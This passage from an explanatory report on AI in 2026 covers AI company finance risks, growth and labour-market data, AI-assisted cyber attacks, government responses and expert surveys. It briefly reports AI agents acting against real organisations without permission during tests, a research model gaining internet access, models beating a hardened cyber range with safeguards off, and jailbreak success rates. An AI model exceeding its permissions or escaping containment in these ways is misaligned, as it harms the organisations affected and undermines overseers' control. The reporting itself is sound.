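More recent figures are mixed. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Customers may have switched to Anthropic or Google, in which case the industry's revenue could still be growing quickly. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according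 to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So it spent about $2 for every $1 it earned.

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle, which own the largest data centres and are known as hyperscalers, are on track to invest over $800 billion in 2026, according to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a Truthdig opinion piece critical of the industry. This would be the first time their investment exceeded the cash their businesses bring in. The piece also cites a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic needs revenue of $600 billion a year to earn a 20% return on the money invested in it. For comparison, Alphabet's annual revenue is about $470 billion.

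Borrowing fills part of the gap. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt this year. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, which covers the same Bank of England assessment, reports that this is more than twice last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

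Much of the risk doesn't appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. For example, a separate company might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre that a hyperscaler has promised to rent for many years. The lender relies on that promise, but the debt belongs to the separate company. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and such commitments at more than $4 trillion in total, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

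### How the loop could run backwards

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to another (The Business Times, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

Financing is circular when a supplier helps its customers pay. For example, a chipmaker might guarantee a $10 billion loan to a data-centre company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, its share price goes up, and it can afford to guarantee more loans. If the data-centre company then fails, the chipmaker must repay the lender and loses a customer. Nvidia has backed other companies in the AI supply chain in this way.

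In July, the Bank said that investors' bets on AI depend on widespread profitable use, successful building of data centres and easy access to finance (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026)). Access to finance itself depends on investors' confidence, so the feedback loop can also run in reverse. If customers spend less on AI than investors expected, share prices fall and lenders charge more. AI companies then buy fewer chips and their models improve more slowly, so customers have less reason to increase their spending. Lenders may also refuse to fund sound projects because similar ones have failed.

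Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can make a fall in prices worse. Suppose a fund owns $100 of AI shares and borrowed half the money. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $90, but the fund still owes $50, so only $40 is its own. To bring its debt back to half the value of its shares, it has to sell $10 of shares and repay part of the loan, and the sale pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares. The Bank estimates that a crash in AI shares could cut the UK's GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

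Markets went through a small version of this in November. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week and then recovered some of it. According to World Journal, the Bank thought hedge funds had amplified the swings by reducing their borrowing, but it saw little effect on other markets. In a worse fall, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses, which would raise borrowing costs for everyone.

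A financial crash would slow AI development but not reverse it. The chips would still exist, and their owners might rent them out cheaply, as the owners of fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com crash of 2000. Chips go out of date faster than cables, so the cheap computing power would not stay useful for as long. AI companies could also keep improving their software on the chips they already had. If the returns to research effort are high enough, a crash and a software intelligence explosion could happen in the same year, provided the companies could still pay for electricity and staff.

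Success could also slow the loop by making borrowing more expensive. In July, the Bank of England found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, it thought their borrowing might be large enough to push up interest rates around the world. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes a 3.3% fall in American housing investment to competition from data centres. The conflict in the Middle East had also raised interest rates, so data centres may explain only part of the fall.

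### Growth figures that can't isolate AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means output rose by about 1.1% in three months and would rise by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year. The pace often changes within a year. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

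AI clearly contributed to the latest figure. According to Rainey's account of the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside it is useless, so this growth isn't evidence that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive.

The investment boom adds less to American output than the amount spent, because some of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $100 import, so GDP doesn't change.

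Growth estimates also depend on how prices are measured. The first estimate of US growth in the third quarter was 3.4%, and part of the later increase came from new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If companies spend 10% more on software, they are buying about 6% more of it if prices rose by 4%, but 10% more if prices stayed the same. Software prices are hard to measure when the product keeps getting better, and AI products improve especially quickly.

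Productivity is closer to what the growth models describe. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The past year's growth was therefore no faster than the average since 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT came out. The economist Gregory Daco also thinks the recent gains predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026).

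AI has raised productivity in particular jobs. In a study of a large call centre described by SIEPR, an AI assistant raised output by 15% overall and by 30% among the least skilled staff. The effect of such gains on the whole economy is smaller. If AI raised output by 15% in a tenth of all work over three years, national productivity would grow only about half a percentage point a year faster. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of American firms use AI, and many of those use it for only one or two functions. Measured productivity can also fall at first while companies reorganise.

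An acceleration could stay hidden for some time. If AI sales started at $50 billion a year, about the same as OpenAI's today, and tripled every year, they would at first be a small share of a $33 trillion economy.

| Year | AI sales | Share of the economy | Percentage points added to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | 0.15% | – |
| 1 | $150 billion | 0.45% | 0.3 |
| 2 | $450 billion | 1.4% | 0.9 |
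| 3 | $1,350 billion | 4.1% | 2.7 |

The first year's contribution would be too small to distinguish from the usual swings in growth. The second year's would be as large as the Bureau of Economic Analysis's revision between October and November. Economists might notice something unusual only in the third year, when AI sales would be 27 times their starting level.

These figures are too high if customers pay for AI by spending less on other things, and too low if AI gives people benefits that GDP doesn't count. If someone asks a free chatbot a question instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300 even though the person is better off. When an AI company uses its models to do research faster, GDP may not change until the company has something new to sell.

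### Record profits and a shrinking labour share

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (Hindustan Times, republished from the Wall Street Journal). This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of all income. Models of automation predict a falling labour share, but this decline began long before generative AI, as the share peaked at about 58% in 1970.

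On another official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, labour's share was 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It is now 53.0%. Most of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT. Economists blame cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Part of the fall is an accounting effect, because the statistics count what many law-firm and hedge-fund partners earn as profit instead of pay.

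AI may have contributed to the recent fall in the labour share without replacing any workers. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth as many employees. When spending moves towards companies like Alphabet or Nvidia, profits grow faster than wages, even if every worker keeps the same job. Profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic. If the AI boom ended, some of these profits would disappear and the labour share might rise, but workers would hardly be better off.

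Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that because AI can do some of the work of highly paid people, a computer science graduate may still find a job but earn less than expected.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is replacing workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with workers the same age in less exposed occupations. They controlled for company-wide events such as hiring freezes. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others.

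The November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used data through September, put the relative fall at 16%. The latest version, which uses the records of millions of workers through June 2026, puts it at 19%. News reports often compare this with an earlier estimate of 13%, which used a different method. By the newest method, the relative fall was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

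Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* that after November 2022, young people's employment fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. The 19% gap reflects both changes (89 is 19% less than 110), so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people's jobs in the more exposed occupations disappeared.

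Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their own work. It fell for young people in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. We would expect this from a technology trained largely on text.

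Other data partly support the finding. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who used résumés and job advertisements and found a similar result for junior workers. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that employment among 22- to 24-year-olds fell in the industries most exposed to AI, with no such fall among older workers there. But Klement points out in *Graduating in the age of AI* (2026) that some of these trends began during the pandemic.

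The timing makes it harder to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. According to two papers that SIEPR cites, hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the fall among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause. They accept that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and that it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their results as early signs, not an estimate of what AI has caused.

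Household surveys show much less sign that AI is replacing workers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026. If AI were replacing new graduates, their unemployment should have risen relative to that of older graduates and of young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise, even after including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

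The pattern in Canada is almost the reverse of the one in the American payroll data. The monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might take over, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring for coding jobs did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but companies had hired unusually many programmers during the pandemic.

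The payroll and unemployment results can both be right. A graduate who becomes a waiter because nobody is hiring junior programmers is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. AI may therefore be changing which jobs young people can get before it changes how many of them work. The Canadian data are harder to reconcile with the payroll study and are a good reason not to attribute the whole 19% gap to AI.

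### Few signs that job losses feed on themselves

There is little sign so far of a downward spiral in which job losses reduce spending and so cause more job losses. The Rio Times reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, faster than in the second, although it was little changed in October. Rising share prices have made many households richer, so a crash in AI shares may now threaten spending more than AI taking people's jobs does.

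The latest jobs report showed that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*. But unemployment was only 4%, and revisions can change a single month's figure a lot.

Slow wage growth is a possible warning sign. Pay was rising about 3% a year, more slowly than prices. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics was surprised that pay growth was so weak when unemployment was so low, and speculated that companies' use of AI was partly responsible. However, the payroll study found little effect on base pay, and higher energy prices also help explain why pay isn't keeping up with inflation. If AI eventually pushed wages down, workers would have less to spend, but companies would also have less reason to automate because labor would be cheaper.

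Politics seems more likely to slow the process than to speed it up. Anger about the cost of living helped the Democrats win the midterm elections, according to Hindustan Times. Jason Draho of UBS, a bank, expects political resistance to limit how far labour's share of income can fall. But voters who are angry about prices won't necessarily support measures to protect jobs from AI.

The most plausible feedback loop in the data is slow. Erik Brynjolfsson worries about a labour market that keeps its overall level of employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp" for beginners, as he says in The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). Experienced workers are doing well partly because they know things that AI can't learn from text. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will have that experience in ten years, and companies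 may then automate senior jobs because they can't fill them. Or they might start training beginners again once experienced staff become expensive. Employment data from 2026 can't show which they will do, and AI may learn the senior jobs long before experienced workers become scarce.

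## Security incidents and government responses

A new AI model can change what cyber attackers do within weeks, and companies and governments then have to react. Their reactions affect how fast AI develops next and who can use it. Employers may respond to AI more slowly, taking years to change how they hire and train people.

### A test network that should have lasted longer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten the hardest, called Zero Energy.

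AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps. Earlier networks contained a deliberate way in, but this one did not. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

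| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the software lacked recent security updates and that a setup error let the models reach internal systems too easily. But a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner might have made the models more effective, so AISI treats the results as a minimum.

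In September, the testing company Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Irregular's and AISI's tests used different targets, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the difference in their results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, doesn't regard AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks unaided, since many are less secure than Zero Energy.

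The low cost matters as much as the success rate. If attacks succeeded on only one real network in fifty, and failed attempts cost the same $168, a criminal would pay about $8,400 for each break-in. Many companies would lose far more than that from a one-day outage.

Criminals can't simply buy the version that AISI tested. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It then strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors users it considers high-risk, so it may notice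 repeated attempts.

These safeguards do nothing about models that anyone can download and modify. Through most of 2025, these open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but AISI later measured a gap of 4 to 7 months. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. That date is uncertain, and AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

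### More attacks through old weaknesses

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools, originally designed to test an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

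They exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. Cheap automated attacks can therefore reach organisations that were once not worth a criminal's time, like the clinic in the earlier example.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Some of the rise may be because victims looked harder for signs of AI after the NCSC's warnings.

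Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's count doesn't separate them from the rest, and one attack on a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports.

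One of the November attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits to millions of people in Britain. The department detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November and took services offline. Payments continued, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the department had no evidence of lost customer data. By the following Monday, Burnham had described the attack as apparently AI-enabled and ordered a review of defences across government. He has not said which AI tools the attackers used, so outsiders can't judge how much AI contributed. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services were still offline a week after the attack.

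AI agents have also acted against real organisations without permission during tests, as several AI companies and AISI itself have disclosed.

### Whether attackers or defenders gained

In October, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) describes how PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

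By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys. There were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This was a fairly good result for defenders, because AI had helped them find the flaws and the first successful attacks that SC Media describes hit decoys.

Releasing a repair for a software flaw shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose 30% of site owners install a repair on the first day and 80% within five days. If attackers need five days to work out how to exploit the flaw, 20% of sites are still vulnerable when they start. If AI lets them do it in one day, 70% of sites are still vulnerable. Defenders can therefore find and repair flaws faster and still be worse off if owners don't install the repairs sooner.

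In a 2025 forecast, NCSC analysts expected this interval, then measured in days, to shrink further, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't. The events of 2026 fit that forecast well. Large organisations with security teams could respond to the PHP flaws within hours, while attackers made much of their progress against neglected systems.

Attackers seem to have gained more from AI than defenders in 2026, mostly because so many organisations had neglected basic security. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers' advantage may not last, because defenders can run the same models on their own software before anyone attacks it,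 and they can see parts of their systems that outsiders can't. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* says that AI has helped the British government find weaknesses that would previously have taken weeks or months to uncover.

The obstacles to defending UK organisations against AI-powered cyber attacks are mostly money, staff and old equipment. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that organisations have for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap". The UK government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important systems, a total of about £2 per person. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair weaknesses within hours instead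 of days. It also tells them to take systems offline if nobody can scan, repair or monitor them, which is hard for a hospital to do with equipment it uses every day.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The US government acted fastest when it used an existing power. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

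Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need something close to permission, whatever the order says. This gives the government considerable power to slow companies down. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. If companies don't know what would lead to another withdrawal, they can't easily design their models or safeguards to avoid one.

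On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

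Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the accord, which is much faster than most legislation. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

### State laws and their waiting periods

Three American states have gone beyond voluntary commitments. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents.

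New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. OpenAI, with current sales of about $50 billion a year, takes in that much in about ten minutes, so bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine.

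Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A report after 15 days can help investigators and lawmakers learn from an incident, but it comes too late to warn other potential victims. Attackers broke into the PHP decoys within five days of the repairs, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over Zero Energy. A British bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

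That bill also shows how long legislation can take. In April, UK ministers told business leaders that it was already going through Parliament and that they would shortly publish a national cyber plan. At the start of December, the bill was still not law and the plan was due the following week.

### Talks between rivals

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering some models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreign users could still reach them through websites and apps. The controls are only a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance.

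The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), so it would do little to keep cheap open models away from criminals. It might slow the spread of some advanced Chinese systems to other countries, but it could also encourage rivals to develop their own.

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US,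 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). An incident channel could help prevent the dangerous misreadings described in theories of AI racing, but only if officials use it during a crisis.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

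On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though AISI stressed that it was highly uncertain. Burnham published the letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026) the next day and set up a cabinet committee on AI. He also wants a stronger agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. The G20 leaders won't meet until November of that year, and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long to act.

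### OpenAI's pauses and the argument over a speed limit

AI companies can stop their own work much faster than governments can stop it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

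OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI's leading models now train without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the systems that contain them. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI also reviews each model before its own staff can use it widely, and again before release.

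The pause probably had little effect on the overall pace. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after resuming work, and its competitors had been free to continue. The new reviews could matter more because they apply to every future model. They could make each cycle of the research loop take longer.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

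Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at coding or research without making it better at predicting text. Companies could therefore stay within the limit while their models kept improving in other ways.

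This is a serious objection to perplexity, but not to having a limit. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but METR's experience shows that models can quickly become too capable for a set of tests to measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also finds that leading companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much computing power it uses. Without these figures, rivals and governments would struggle to tell whether a company was keeping to an agreement.

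### Reactions that slow the loops and reactions that feed them

OpenAI's pauses and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models were balancing reactions, but each lasted less than three weeks. Safeguards and limits on access last longer. They slow misuse more than research, because a company's own staff can still use its best models to build the next ones. Required audits and reviews could slow the research loop if companies have to wait for the results.

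Other reactions strengthen the feedback loops. An organisation that must repair weaknesses within hours will probably need AI to do it, so each wave of attacks gives AI companies more customers and money for chips. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* reasonably encourages this use, but it means that AI can create both a problem and the demand for its solution. Rivalry between countries also discourages restraint. Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

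Security failures could also affect AI research directly. AI agents that do research inside a company can access its most sensitive code and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the AI systems it helps to build.

The next table compares some of the longer waits with the pace of AI progress. According to ITPro, by February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete from eight months to under five, and newer models have improved faster still. The three-month figure is for the broader trend that Chan and colleagues extrapolate.

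| Response | Wait | Growth in task length, doubling every 5 months | Growth, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord to minimum standards | 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Promise of a UK cyber plan to expected publication | 8 months | 3 times | 6 times |
| Burnham's warning to the G20 summit | 12 months | 5 times | 16 times |
| Signing of the Illinois law to the first required audits | about 17 months | 11 times | 51 times |

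A rule that describes particular models or tests could be out of date before it takes effect, although the trends may slow, and a model that can complete tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as dangerous. Rules that give an agency the power to respond, or that apply to whatever a company builds next, should last longer. The Commerce Department, OpenAI and PHP's developers responded fastest in 2026, and all three already had the power to respond.

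Some security fixes will be slow even when everyone agrees they are needed. In early December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. Britain had already planned to replace encryption that is vulnerable to quantum computers, on an NCSC timetable that runs to 2035.

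## Expert surveys, scenarios and war games

AI has never done most intellectual work, so past data can't show what happens once it does. Forecasters therefore also rely on judgement, which they gather from interviews, surveys, market prices, written scenarios and games.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

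However, 16 also had technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive, such as limits on computing power or data. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, so a researcher could accept the idea without expecting the growth rate to keep rising.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to AI that does research by itself, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even people can't recognise such ideas in advance. Company researchers said they had seen similar objections turn out to be wrong. One academic said colleagues might call anyone who raised the subject a crackpot. Sceptics replied that AI companies attract believers and have to impress investors.

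The counts are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who dismiss the subject are less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it.

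Some of the counts are also unclear. In the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies to keep their best research AI to themselves, but in the main text it was half of the 20 who answered clearly. As of 2026, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 but limits what it can do in advanced AI research, which fits a middle position that some interviewees took.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons the researchers gave. Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. Kirgis and colleagues' agents later had much the same difficulty.

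### Agreement about speed, disagreement about consequences

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They asked whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. They measured progress by combining growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

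| Median forecast | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

When specialists and superforecasters imagined AI that could do month-long projects, their views on the speed of AI progress moved close together. But they still disagreed about how even a tenfold acceleration would affect society. Specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were less sure, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme outcomes such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year.

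With 18 participants, the exact percentages mean little, and METR treats them as suggestive. METR later measured an acceleration of about twofold at Anthropic, but it used a different metric, so the result doesn't show whether the forecasts were right.

### Why economists expect modest growth

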